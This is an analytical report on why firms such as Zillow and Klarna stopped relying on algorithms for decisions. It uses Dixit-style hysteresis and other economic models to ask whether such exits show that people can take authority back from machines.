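# Firms that abandoned algorithmic decision-making and what their exits show

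## What it means for a firm to abandon an algorithm

Some companies let a computer system make a decision that their staff used to make, and later stop. In November 2021 the American property website Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its iBuyer business. An iBuyer makes fast cash offers for homes at prices that a model calculates, then resells the homes. Zillow (2021) said that home prices had been far less predictable than it expected. It also cut about a quarter of its workforce.

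Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 it began recruiting human agents again. In an interview that appeared in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.

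When a firm abandons an algorithm, it may show that firms can take decisions back from machines, or only that they drop automation when it disappoints them commercially, as they would drop a bad supplier. The difference matters to people who worry that economic decisions will drift beyond human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push firms to cede authority to AI until people lose their influence over the economy, perhaps permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A firm that puts staff back in charge is a small, observable example of people regaining it.

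### Decisions and routine tasks

Algorithmic decision-making means letting a computer system make a business decision that staff used to make, such as what to offer for a house, whom to interview, or how much credit to extend. This includes the common arrangement in which an employee formally approves each decision but nearly always accepts what the system proposes.

Automating a routine task is different from handing a decision to an algorithm. Payroll software applies rules that managers have already chosen, and nobody relies on it for judgement. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar line when they describe competitive pressure that extends beyond routine work to investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources. A firm can take back a routine task if it has workers to do it, but taking back a decision requires people who can judge the matter and managers willing to trust their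 judgement over the machine's.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a firm's algorithm made decisions or only informed them. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental recruiting tool that gave job applicants one to five stars, and dropped it after failing to correct its bias against women. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) relays reports that recruiters consulted the scores but did not rely on them alone. No public record shows how often a low score ended an application, so it is unclear whether the tool ever decided who got a job.

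A single customer service chat can involve both retrieving information and making decisions. Telling a customer when a payment is due is retrieval, but deciding whether to waive a late fee or whose account of a disputed purchase to believe has financial consequences. Klarna reported that its assistant handled two-thirds of its service chats in the first month (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*), but that figure doesn't separate retrieval from decisions. Klarna's experience therefore bears less directly on algorithmic decision-making than Zillow's, where the model's output fed straight into purchases worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

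### Kinds of exit

In this report, an exit is a firm's decision to stop using an algorithmic system for some function. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted gone, 24 of which their owners had abandoned, and defines abandonment as stopping because of harm that the system does or might do. That definition would exclude Zillow, which stopped to protect its earnings. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) counts any organisational decision to stop building or using an AI system, whatever the motive, and reserves the term "non-development" for systems that nobody began. It treats abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. Our definition of exit is close to this one but requires that the system was in use, because a project that ends before then has not taken over any decisions from people.

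The important difference between cases of abandonment is what happens to the work afterwards. A firm may leave the line of business, so that nobody there makes the decision any longer. It may hand the decision back to people, which is called revocation. Revocation is full if people take back the whole function and partial if the system keeps some of it. A firm may also pause the system with the option of resuming, or change vendors, so that a different system makes the decision.

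One of these categories can turn into another over time. In October 2021 Zillow said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Within weeks the pause had become permanent, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021).

An older literature on information systems offers a classification of its own. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020), in *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, reviewed 55 studies and found five ways in which use of a system ends:

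- rejection before anyone adopts it;
- regressive discontinuance, soon after adoption;
- quitting after a longer period of use;
- temporary discontinuance;
- replacement by another system.

Pauses and changes of vendor fit this scheme easily, but revocation does not, because "quitting" covers both a firm that rehires its clerks and a firm that shuts the department. Most of the research also concerned individual users, and only nine of the studies dealt with decisions by organisations. In one of their examples, the supermarket chain Lidl gave up on a new inventory system after seven years and an estimated half a billion euros, but this reversal fell short of revocation because Lidl went back to its older software.

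Zillow's exit was not a revocation either, because the pricing decision largely ceased to exist at the company instead of passing to a person there. Zillow could have kept buying houses and asked human valuers to set the prices, but it did not. On the earnings call that Zillow (2021) held the same day, its co-founder and chief executive, Rich Barton, instead laid out a plan to help owners sell their homes through Zillow's own services or through partners, without Zillow as the main buyer.

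Klarna comes closer, because it promised customers they could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, which by November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025), so this was at most a partial revocation. Even that claim needs checking, because The Star reported that the pilot began with two agents and that Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents whose work Klarna outsourced. To that extent, the plan was to replace some human agents with others.

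Repairs and overrides resemble exits but are lesser interventions. In a repair, the owner corrects the system and keeps it running, for instance by retraining a model or adding a check on its output. Johnson and colleagues distinguish repair from abandonment because abandonment ends the use of that type of automation altogether. Barton told investors that Zillow had faced much the same choice. It could have blamed its errors on freak events, adjusted its models and pressed on, but he thought it naive to expect no further shocks. In an override, an employee sets aside one output, as social workers do when they disagree with a tool that screens calls, and the system goes on to the next case. Frequent overrides preserve some human judgement within a firm, which may make a later exit easier, but they leave the system in place. A repair shades into partial revocation when the new check gives people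 the final say over a whole class of cases.

A firm can switch a system off without restoring the people who used to do its work. Frimpong uses the term "capability debris" for the skill and confidence that an organisation loses while a machine decides, and argues that withdrawal does not bring them back. The firm still has to pay for hiring, training, rebuilding systems and recovering lost know-how, which together can be called the return cost. The argument is plausible and draws on research into how automation erodes operators' skills, but it offers little evidence about actual withdrawals. Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account describes how three years with the tool affected Amazon's recruiters. The size of the return cost in any given firm is mostly unknown.

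Some writers want firms to make it easier from the start to abandon an algorithm. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, recommends that every team keep a register of what it has delegated and remain able to reassign the work to people "without friction or stigma". It gives as its reason that organisations under pressure to produce tend to keep delegating more. The recommendation is not evidence of how many firms do this.

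### Underperforming and outcompeting algorithms

An algorithm is underperforming if it earns the firm less than the human alternative would, after all costs, and outcompeting if it earns more. Both terms refer to the firm's own profit, not to how sophisticated or accurate the system is.

A system can work well technically and still underperform. Its forecasts may be good on average, but a few large errors can wipe out the gains from the rest. Checking its output may cost as much as the wages it saves, or too few customers may want what it offers. Zillow gave several reasons for its exit besides forecasting error. It told investors that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it, and Zillow's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) again listed a poor return on equity and a narrow customer base alongside risk and volatility. A more accurate model would have eased some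 of these problems but might not have solved them.

In its first month, Klarna's assistant matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two, according to figures published by FF News. A year later, Siemiatkowski still concluded that quality had fallen. The figures and his conclusion can both be right, because a satisfaction score after a short chat may not reflect what a frustrated customer does next.

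A mediocre system can also outcompete people if it is cheap enough. According to Fortune (2025), Klarna found that chatbots were cheaper than people but worse at some jobs. For a profit-seeking firm, a chatbot that irritates a few customers still outcompetes people if the wages it saves exceed the business it loses. The firm counts harm to outsiders only if that harm comes back to it as a fine, a lawsuit or a boycott.

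Losing money also does not prove that an algorithm has underperformed in this sense. Zillow reported that its home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter of 2021, while its internet and media segment made $130 million. Buying homes the way Zillow did was unprofitable, but human valuers facing the same market might not have done better. If they would have lost as much, the fault lay with the business, and the episode shows almost nothing about how algorithms compare with people. Firms rarely keep a human version of a function running once they have automated it, so outsiders, and often the firm itself, have to estimate the comparison on which the definition rests.

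### What each reading predicts

The hopeful view, which can be called the reversibility reading, is that firms keep real authority over the decisions they delegate and can take them back, even if doing so sometimes hurts them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the underlying idea that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge, so they can depend on a system without being subject to it.

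The profit reading holds that firms abandon only the algorithms that underperform. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who accept it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives a formal version, in which once an AI agent's risk-adjusted cost falls below a given worker's, the cheapest allocation of the work never returns to that worker. This result depends heavily on human costs and organisational constraints staying fixed and switching costs being negligible. It allows a reversal if workers become more skilled, the AI becomes riskier or a new regulation intervenes. The profit reading is therefore consistent with exits and indicates which ones to expect.

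Under both readings, a firm would abandon an algorithm that underperforms, so an exit of that kind cannot show which reading is right. If people really did take over, the exit still shows that the firm could find people to do the work and could bear the return cost. It does not show whether a firm would switch back to people when the algorithm was earning more than they would.

The two readings differ most over which firms exit and why. On the profit reading, exits should occur mostly among firms whose systems earn less than people would, and for financial reasons such as losses, departing customers or expensive errors. The reversibility reading predicts that some firms will abandon systems that gave them a competitive advantage, even at some cost, for reasons such as fairness to applicants or a wish to keep a person answerable.

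A firm's stated reasons are poor evidence of whether it abandoned an algorithm to protect profits or to take a decision back from a machine. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspect that shareholder pressure or financial projections drove some withdrawals but do not appear in those documents. Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons for abandonment into six groups (ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, scarce resources and legal concerns) and find many cases in which ethics was not the motive. Exits caused by legal pressure are hard to classify. If a fine is large enough to make a profitable system unprofitable, the firm may drop the system to protect its profits, but the people who wrote the law have still taken a decision back from a machine.

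Comparing a firm with its rivals can help explain why it abandoned an algorithm, without relying on anyone to be candid. If competitors keep the same kind of system and prosper, the firm probably ran it badly or chose a poor moment. If they all give it up, the problem is more likely to be the technology or the whole line of business. An exit is evidence that automation can be reversed only if the firm goes back to people and survives while its rivals stay automated, which is rarer. Kulveit and colleagues expect a firm in that position to be at a serious disadvantage, and potentially uncompetitive.

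Finally, a firm's reason for abandoning an algorithm affects how long the exit should last. If firms exit only because a system underperforms, they should automate again once the system improves or human labour becomes more expensive. The automation may return in another form, place or product, so a search for the original name alone can easily miss it. An exit made because the firm wants people to decide should outlast the next improvement in the technology. A year without a return is therefore weak evidence of a lasting choice, but the evidence is stronger if better systems come on the market during that time and the firm still leaves the decision to its staff.

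## When economic theory expects a firm to go back to people

Four quantities are enough to turn the profit reading into a rule. Let A be the yearly profit a firm earns when an algorithm makes a decision, H the yearly profit it would earn if people made it, K the return cost, and r the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the firm could get by putting its money elsewhere. If A and H never change, going back to people adds H − A to profit each year, and a permanent stream of that size is worth (H − A)/r today. A profit-seeking firm therefore goes back when

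(H − A)/r > K.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has revenue of $100 million a year. Its human process would cost $95 million and its algorithm costs $85 million, so H is $5 million and A is $15 million. Going back would lower profit by $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth $100 million today. The firm would also have to pay a return cost of, say, $10 million, so under the rule, it should keep the algorithm.

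The firm could still afford to ignore the rule and put people back. Financing the return cost at 10% would take $1 million a year. The firm would then make $4 million a year, but its owners would be $11 million a year worse off than they could be. Whether they accept that depends on the firm's slack, the loss of profit it can bear before owners, lenders or rivals force it to change course.

Now suppose that rivals automate too and pass part of the savings on to customers, so that prices fall by 8% while the firm sells as much as before. Revenue drops to $92 million. The algorithm earns $7 million and the human process loses $3 million, or $4 million with the return cost. Under the rule, the firm should still keep the algorithm, because the price cut takes $8 million from both sides and H − A is still minus $10 million. Before prices fell, a manager who wanted people to decide, for reasons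 of fairness for example, could have ignored the rule and still made a profit, but now someone would have to cover the losses.

If every firm goes back to people at the same time, costs rise across the industry, prices return to their old, higher level, and every firm survives, making $4 million a year after the cost of returning. But any one firm could then earn $15 million by automating again while the others kept their staff, so the arrangement would last only if something prevented that.

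Errors can reverse the comparison. Suppose the algorithm's mistakes cost the firm $15 million a year in revenue. At the old prices, A falls to zero while H is still $5 million. Going back is then worth $50 million and costs $10 million, so revocation pays. At the lower prices, the algorithm loses $8 million a year and people would lose $3 million. People are still the better option by $5 million a year, but the firm would keep losing money with them, so it would do better to close the business if closing is cheap. The simple rule therefore leaves out a second condition for revocation, which is that the human process has to earn enough to cover the return cost. A firm that meets the first condition but not the second leaves the line of business.

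| Situation ($ million a year) | Algorithm (A) | People (H) | People, after return cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Prices down 8% | 7 | −3 | −4 |
| Old prices, algorithm makes costly errors | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Prices down 8%, algorithm makes costly errors | −8 | −3 | −4 |

### Why firms keep a losing system

The rule assumes that the firm knows A and H and that neither will change. Dixit (1989) dropped that assumption in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*. He studied a firm that must pay a one-off cost to enter a market and another to leave it. Its selling price follows a random walk, so nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall next. An active firm holds an option to leave, and an idle firm holds an option to enter. When a firm uses either option, it pays the one-off cost and also gives up the chance to wait and see.

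The solution is a pair of trigger prices. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and it leaves only when the price is below its variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two triggers it carries on as before. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the firm's present behaviour depends on its past as well as on current conditions. In Dixit's numerical solutions the effect was significant even when the one-off costs were small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes how firms consequently stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses.

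The choice between an algorithm and people has the same form. In the example, the simple rule tells the firm to go back once people would earn $1 million a year more than the algorithm, since that is the interest on the return cost. Suppose instead that the gap H − A moves at random, with no trend and a standard deviation of σ over a year, and that switching costs K in either direction. Dixit's method then gives a trigger x that solves

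x − tanh(βx)/β = rK, where β = √(2r)/σ.

With σ at $2 million, the firm goes back to people only when they would earn about $4.4 million a year more than the algorithm. With σ at $3 million the trigger rises to about $5.6 million, so the firm in the example keeps its faulty algorithm for now, even though it earns $5 million less than people would. If the switching cost K is $1 million instead of $10 million, the simple rule puts the trigger at $0.1 million, but with σ at $2 million the firm still waits for a gap of about $1.9 million. It waits because the algorithm may recover, and switching back to it would mean paying a second time.

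Managers who expect AI to improve have a further reason to wait. Suppose a firm expects the next version of its algorithm to remove the costly errors. Going back to people then earns an extra $5 million a year only until that version arrives. Two years of this are worth $8.7 million today, less than the $10 million cost of going back, while three years are worth $12.4 million. The firm goes back only if it expects the fault to last about three years, or longer if automating again also costs money. A firm that believes forecasts of rapid progress may therefore keep a system that everyone there agrees is worse than the staff it replaced, so its reluctance would not prove that it had lost the ability to go back.

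Uncertainty can also lead a firm to quit early. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may abandon one sooner than the simple rule implies, sometimes while the project is still expected to make a profit. An algorithm on trial is more like a research project than a working department, so firms may drop pilots quickly but take longer to withdraw systems they already depend on.

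### Market selection

A firm can end up following the profit rule without understanding it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the firms that make profits survive in the market, whatever they were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call them wise even though they found it by luck.

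In the same way, half the managers in an industry might automate out of enthusiasm and half might keep their staff on principle, without any of them calculating the costs. Once prices have fallen by 8%, the firms in the example that kept people lose $3 million a year and eventually disappear. The industry then looks as if it had decided to automate. This is a more serious problem for the reversibility reading than greedy managers would be, because the outcome would be the same even if managers sincerely wanted people in charge.

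Two features of the argument leave more room for human decision-makers. First, Alchian holds that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum. He compares the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the competitors loaf. At the old prices, a firm that keeps its staff and makes $5 million a year can last indefinitely. Second, the conditions for survival can change. In Alchian's example, some of the stranded travellers can drive again if the petrol supplies move to another road. If algorithms began to fail across an industry while some firms that had kept their staff were still in business, those firms would prosper, and the industry would return to human decisions without any firm changing its policy.

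Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would be. They argue that the economy has served human interests partly because it needs human labour, a safeguard that weakens as machines replace people. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors will favour businesses built on AI. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few equivalent rules apply to using AI systems. In the model, both pressures raise A relative to H.

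A third pressure on the return cost comes from lost skills. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This can start before any algorithm is better than the people it will replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a later stage, when people have lost the skills they would need to take charge again and the cost of switching the systems off keeps rising. In the example with costly errors, using people would earn the firm $5 million a year more than using the algorithm at the old prices, so the simple rule favors going back as long as K is below $50 million. If lost know-how raises K above that, the firm keeps an algorithm that does worse than people would.

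The two works largely agree on the mechanism, but both argue from incentives, and neither measures how large the cost of returning to people is or how fast it grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably holds that such arguments need separate evidence for each step: the transfer of authority to machines, the erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way to restore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to this whole account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They group AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys a system, so firms, institutions and lawmakers have many chances to intervene between a technical advance and its effects. They expect those effects to come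 slowly even if the technology improves fast, because a better model does not by itself retrain users, reorganise a company or change the law. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, bases their argument about jobs on the same delays.

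If firms adopt algorithms slowly, prices fall later and firms keep their slack for longer. That slack is valuable because it gives them time to find out whether an algorithm works while they still employ people who could replace it. But slow adoption only postpones the pressure to cut costs, and a firm whose rivals take twenty years to automate will eventually face it too. An organisation that needs decades to adopt a better system might also need decades to get rid of a bad one.

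The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can contain the risk by controlling AI systems without first making them share human goals. For a firm considering revocation, the disagreement concerns both how fast AI will spread and whether anyone will use the chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes its view as a prescription as well as a prediction. A single firm that returned decisions to people could still go under, whereas a law that applied to all firms could protect each of them from being undercut.

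### Automation that hurts every firm

In the worked example, each firm makes $7 million after automation has lowered prices, compared with $5 million when they all employed people, so the firms have no joint financial reason to go back. A larger fall in prices, of 12%, would give them one. An automated firm would then make $3 million, less than the $4 million it could earn if every firm went back to people. But no firm could afford to go first, because a firm that went back alone would lose $7 million a year, before its return cost.

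In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) derive such a trap from the fact that workers are also customers. In their model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm wages, but the worker who did it then has less to spend, and all the firms share the lost sales.

With one set of illustrative values in the paper, a firm saves $70 for every $100 of wages, because AI does the same work for $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or transfers replace 30% of the income they lose, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that automated bears only $3.50 of that loss, far less than the $70 it saves. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the firm eventually stops, but too late. With these values and a very large number of competitors,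 firms automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole $35 loss itself.

Automating up to this point is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so promises of restraint don't hold. Firms that formed a pact would consider only the sales their own group loses, and each member would gain by cheating. Better AI makes the problem worse if the machines also produce more per task, because each firm then automates further to take customers from the others, and none gains any because they all do it. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits help somewhat, while a universal basic income supports living standards but doesn't change the incentive.

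The model has one industry and one period, so no firm in it ever reverses a decision. It is relevant to revocation only indirectly, because it shows that firms can regret automation collectively while none has an individual reason to undo it. The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely given past experience, but they say the profit losses they predict would require larger and faster layoffs than had occurred when they wrote. For now the model is a warning about a possible future, and it cannot explain why any particular firm has kept its algorithm.

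In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) change one assumption and reach a more hopeful result. In their model of a local service economy, a firm that keeps a full team earns more from each additional customer than an automated firm does, because people can customise the service, check it and take responsibility for it. The firm must pay its team's wages regardless of demand, whereas an automated firm buys most of its capacity as orders come in. Employing people therefore pays when demand is high, which happens when other firms also employ people.

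An example with invented numbers shows how this produces two stable outcomes. Suppose automation saves a firm $5 million in wages, and a full team earns it an extra ten cents on every dollar of local demand. If all other firms keep their teams, local demand is $52 million and the team brings in an extra $5.2 million, so the firm keeps it. If the others have automated, demand is only $48 million and the team would bring in $4.8 million, so the firm automates too. Managers are making the right choice for their firm in both cases. Falling wages make it cheaper to rebuild a team, but they also reduce what workers spend, and under the paper's main condition the second effect is stronger.

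In Banerjee and Wang's model, going back to people can be profitable, provided enough firms do it. Returning has a cost, and firms can reorganise only at intervals. From the same starting point, firms may return to people because they expect others to, or automate because they expect others to automate, and either expectation proves correct. A temporary subsidy could tip the economy towards people, and once the economy had recovered far enough, firms would have their own reasons to keep relying on people.

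A return to people becomes less likely as AI improves. The better AI works unattended, the larger the share of firms that must employ people before the next firm profits from doing so. If the required share rises above the current one, firms begin to automate one after another, and they continue even if the technology stops improving. In the paper's central numerical case, employing full teams is the only stable outcome when AI can do little on its own, both outcomes are possible when it is highly autonomous, and automation is the only stable outcome when it is even more autonomous. The argument for a return also fails in any business that earns more from each extra customer with the machine than with people. Since firms with full teams in this model also use AI, a return to people would be at most a partial revocation.

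The two papers differ on whether a firm acting alone ever has reason to go back to people, and the answer depends on whether customers value human involvement enough to pay for it. In both models, a single firm keeps an algorithm that earns more than people would under the conditions it faces.

### What voluntary exits leave out

If firms roughly follow the profit rule, the ones that outsiders see abandoning algorithms are not a fair sample of all the firms that adopted them. This is called a selection effect. Suppose 100 firms hand a decision to an algorithm, and at 80 of them it earns more than people would. None of those 80 goes back voluntarily. At the other 20 the algorithm underperforms, but some of these firms wait for it to improve and others find the cost of returning too high. Perhaps eight go back. A researcher who studied only those eight would find that every firm that tried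 to restore human decisions had succeeded, and would learn nothing about the 80 where the algorithm earned more.

In his essay, Alchian warns about such inferences with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Chance alone would produce such long games among so many players, though they might look like evidence of skill. Alchian says one cannot draw conclusions about a long-lived business without knowing how many started. Similarly, drawing conclusions from exits requires knowing how many firms handed the same kind of decision to an algorithm and never took it back, and that number is missing.

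The sample is skewed in other ways too. Because firms wait until the gap is wide, those that go back tend to be the ones whose algorithms had failed badly. They also tend to have a low return cost, perhaps because they automated recently and could still rehire their former staff. Their experience will make going back look easier than it would be for a firm that had relied on an algorithm for fifteen years. A firm that replaced a profitable algorithm with people and then went bankrupt may appear in the records only as a failed business.

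Because firms can only estimate H, some will give up an algorithm that was earning more than people would. Those that survive this mistake are the evidence that the reversibility reading needs, but an outsider can seldom tell them apart from firms that judged correctly. Two other kinds of evidence depend less on the firm's own estimate. One is withdrawals under legal pressure, which can affect even a profitable system. The other is experiments on people who reject better algorithms, in which the researcher knows which option performs better.

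## Why Zillow stopped buying homes by algorithm

Zillow's exit is unusually well documented in public sources. The company published what it earned on each home, its executives took analysts' questions on the day they closed the business, and a later shareholder lawsuit brought some of its internal practices into court documents. These sources help separate the losses caused by the algorithm from those caused by the people who ran it.

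### How Zillow Offers worked

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from a shareholder lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised the complaint. The complaint gives the shareholders' side, although Zillow's executives described several of the same steps.

Zillow's home-buying process began with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's current value. The Zestimate covered more than 100 million American homes, and anyone could look one up on Zillow's website, according to an earlier ruling by the same U.S. District Court. A newer version used a neural network, a model that learns patterns from data, to estimate a home's value from its features, location and market trends. An owner who liked the estimate could ask Zillow for an offer. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate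 itself to generate initial offers in certain markets.

Zillow had to forecast each home's price three to six months ahead, because it had to renovate and list the home before selling it. On its earnings call, Zillow told investors that the whole plan had rested on this forecast. Barton, the chief executive, said the aim was to be a market maker, meaning a dealer that earns a small, steady margin on many sales and does not bet on where prices are going. To make money, Zillow had to offer enough below the forecast price to cover renovation, holding and selling costs and leave a margin. It also charged the seller a fee in return for speed and certainty.

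Zillow's algorithm had less control over purchases than the phrase "algorithmic home-buying" suggests. Specialist pricing analysts contributed to the offers alongside the algorithm, and managers decided how many homes to buy, how much work to do on them and what to pay contractors.

Some competitors gave people a more clearly defined role. The Real Deal (2021) reported that Orchard, a property start-up, used automated valuation for about 70% of the process and people for the rest, such as when it found too few comparable homes.

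### How a small error erased the margin

Zillow's margin on each home was thin. According to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*, the average home it sold in the third quarter of 2021 went for about $386,800 and had cost $354,500 to buy. Suppose Zillow had forecast that resale price when it made its offer. The first column below uses Zillow's average costs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The other two keep those costs but assume the home sells for less than forecast.

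| | Forecast correct | Price 2% below forecast | Price 5% below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale price | $386,800 | $379,100 | $367,500 |
| Purchase | $354,500 | $354,500 | $354,500 |
| Renovation | $7,400 | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| Holding costs | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Selling costs | $13,300 | $13,300 | $13,300 |
| Interest | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Profit or loss | $7,100 | −$600 | −$12,200 |

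If Zillow forecasts a home's resale price correctly, it keeps $7,100, or 1.8% of that price, before paying for engineers, managers and advertising. A 2% overestimate eliminates this profit. After a 5% overestimate, Zillow would have to sell nearly two more homes at the normal margin to recover the loss.

Delays also cost money, though less. Zillow held the average home for 74 days and spent about $61 a day on interest, property taxes, insurance, utilities and similar costs. Holding it for another two months would cost about $3,700, roughly half the margin.

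### From launch to wind-down

Zillow began buying homes in 2018. GeekWire reported that it aimed to sell 5,000 a month and take in $20 billion a year by 2024. Zillow told investors that its result on each home would stay within two percentage points of breaking even. On a $385,000 home, that allows a profit or loss of up to $7,700.

The pandemic upset this plan twice. In 2020 the housing market briefly froze and Zillow ran down its stock, selling only 583 homes in the third quarter. Then prices rose faster than the company had thought possible, and homes it had bought a few months earlier were worth more than it had forecast. It made about $18,700 before overheads on each home it sold in the first half of 2021, after losing about $5,700 a home in the first nine months of 2020. The gains also came partly from forecasting errors, which happened to favour Zillow.

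Zillow responded by expanding. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that the company decided to buy faster after a good first quarter, while its forecasts were not keeping up with the market. Purchases more than doubled in the second quarter and again in the third, to 9,680 homes. By Zillow's count, that was over a third of the 27,244 homes that all iBuyers bought in the third quarter. Zillow sold only 3,032 homes that quarter, so its stock of unsold homes grew from 3,142 to 9,790. As late as August, Barton was telling investors that Zillow Offers continued to accelerate.

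In mid-October Zillow suspended new purchases. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for 66% of the 650 homes they reviewed, by 4.5% on average. The next day Bloomberg reported that Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business.

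Zillow wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The total was $544 million to $569 million. The company's accounts put the home-buying segment's adjusted loss for the third quarter at $380.8 million, while GeekWire reported $380.1 million. This measure excludes interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. GeekWire put the 25% staff cut at about 2,000 people, but Michigan Public (2021) gave the workforce as just over 6,400, which would make the cut closer to 1,600.

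In his letter to shareholders and on the call, Barton stressed how sharply the profit per home had swung, from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of between 5% and 7% in the fourth. For a home that resells at $386,800, that means going from a gain of $22,300 to a loss of between $19,300 and $27,100.

Zillow reported an average gross loss of $80,771 per home in the third quarter, which makes the quarter look even worse than it was because the figure spreads the write-down on thousands of unsold homes across the 3,032 it sold. The sold homes made an average of about $7,100 each before overheads. The problem was the homes Zillow had bought most recently.

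### Whether the prices were unforecastable

Barton blamed unpredictable prices. Parker said that prices were still rising in the second half of 2021, but much more slowly than before, and that Zillow had paid more for its homes than it now expected to sell them for. An engineer quoted by RealTrends doubted that any iBuyer's model could cope with such changes, because the model has to allow for near-term price movements and turning points are hard to predict.

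The market did become harder for every iBuyer. Zillow's industry figures show that iBuyers' markup on resold homes fell significantly that quarter. Yet RealTrends calculated that Opendoor and Offerpad, two of Zillow's main competitors, improved their results per home in 2021 while Zillow's got worse, even excluding the write-down. The comparison is rough because it divides each company's total profit or loss by the number of homes sold, which makes a company look worse if it has just spent heavily on homes it has not sold yet. But if unpredictable prices had been the whole problem, companies buying the same kind of homes in the same market should have suffered similarly.

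Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told an analyst that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and its operational problems too. But he saw no way around the amount of capital that the home-buying business would need.

### The capital needed to make a profit

Zillow Offers lost money even when its forecasting errors were in its favour. In the first nine months of 2021 it made $97 million on the 7,083 homes it sold, before overheads. After paying for staff, technology, marketing and the upkeep of unsold homes, it lost about $235 million before tax, or $539 million including the write-down. If those costs had stayed the same, it would have had to sell about 24,000 homes at the same average profit to break even without the write-down.

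Expanding Zillow Offers would have put far more money at risk. At the end of September, Zillow held $3.76 billion of homes, up from $491 million at the start of the year, and owed $2.67 billion on its credit lines. Barton asked investors to imagine the business at ten or twenty times its size. At ten times, a proportional write-down would be $3 billion, nearly as much as Zillow's cash and investments. Barton said the company's projections showed a high likelihood that Zillow Offers would at some point endanger the whole firm.

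Zillow was already buying about 3,200 homes a month, almost two-thirds of its public target of 5,000. If it had bought and sold 5,000 a month and held each for 74 days, it would have owned about 12,200 homes at any one time, only a quarter more than it owned in September. It owned so many in September because it was buying three times as many homes as it sold. The need for more capital was a good reason not to expand further, but it cannot explain why the homes Zillow already owned were worth less than it had paid.

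### Sellers who accepted the offers that were too high

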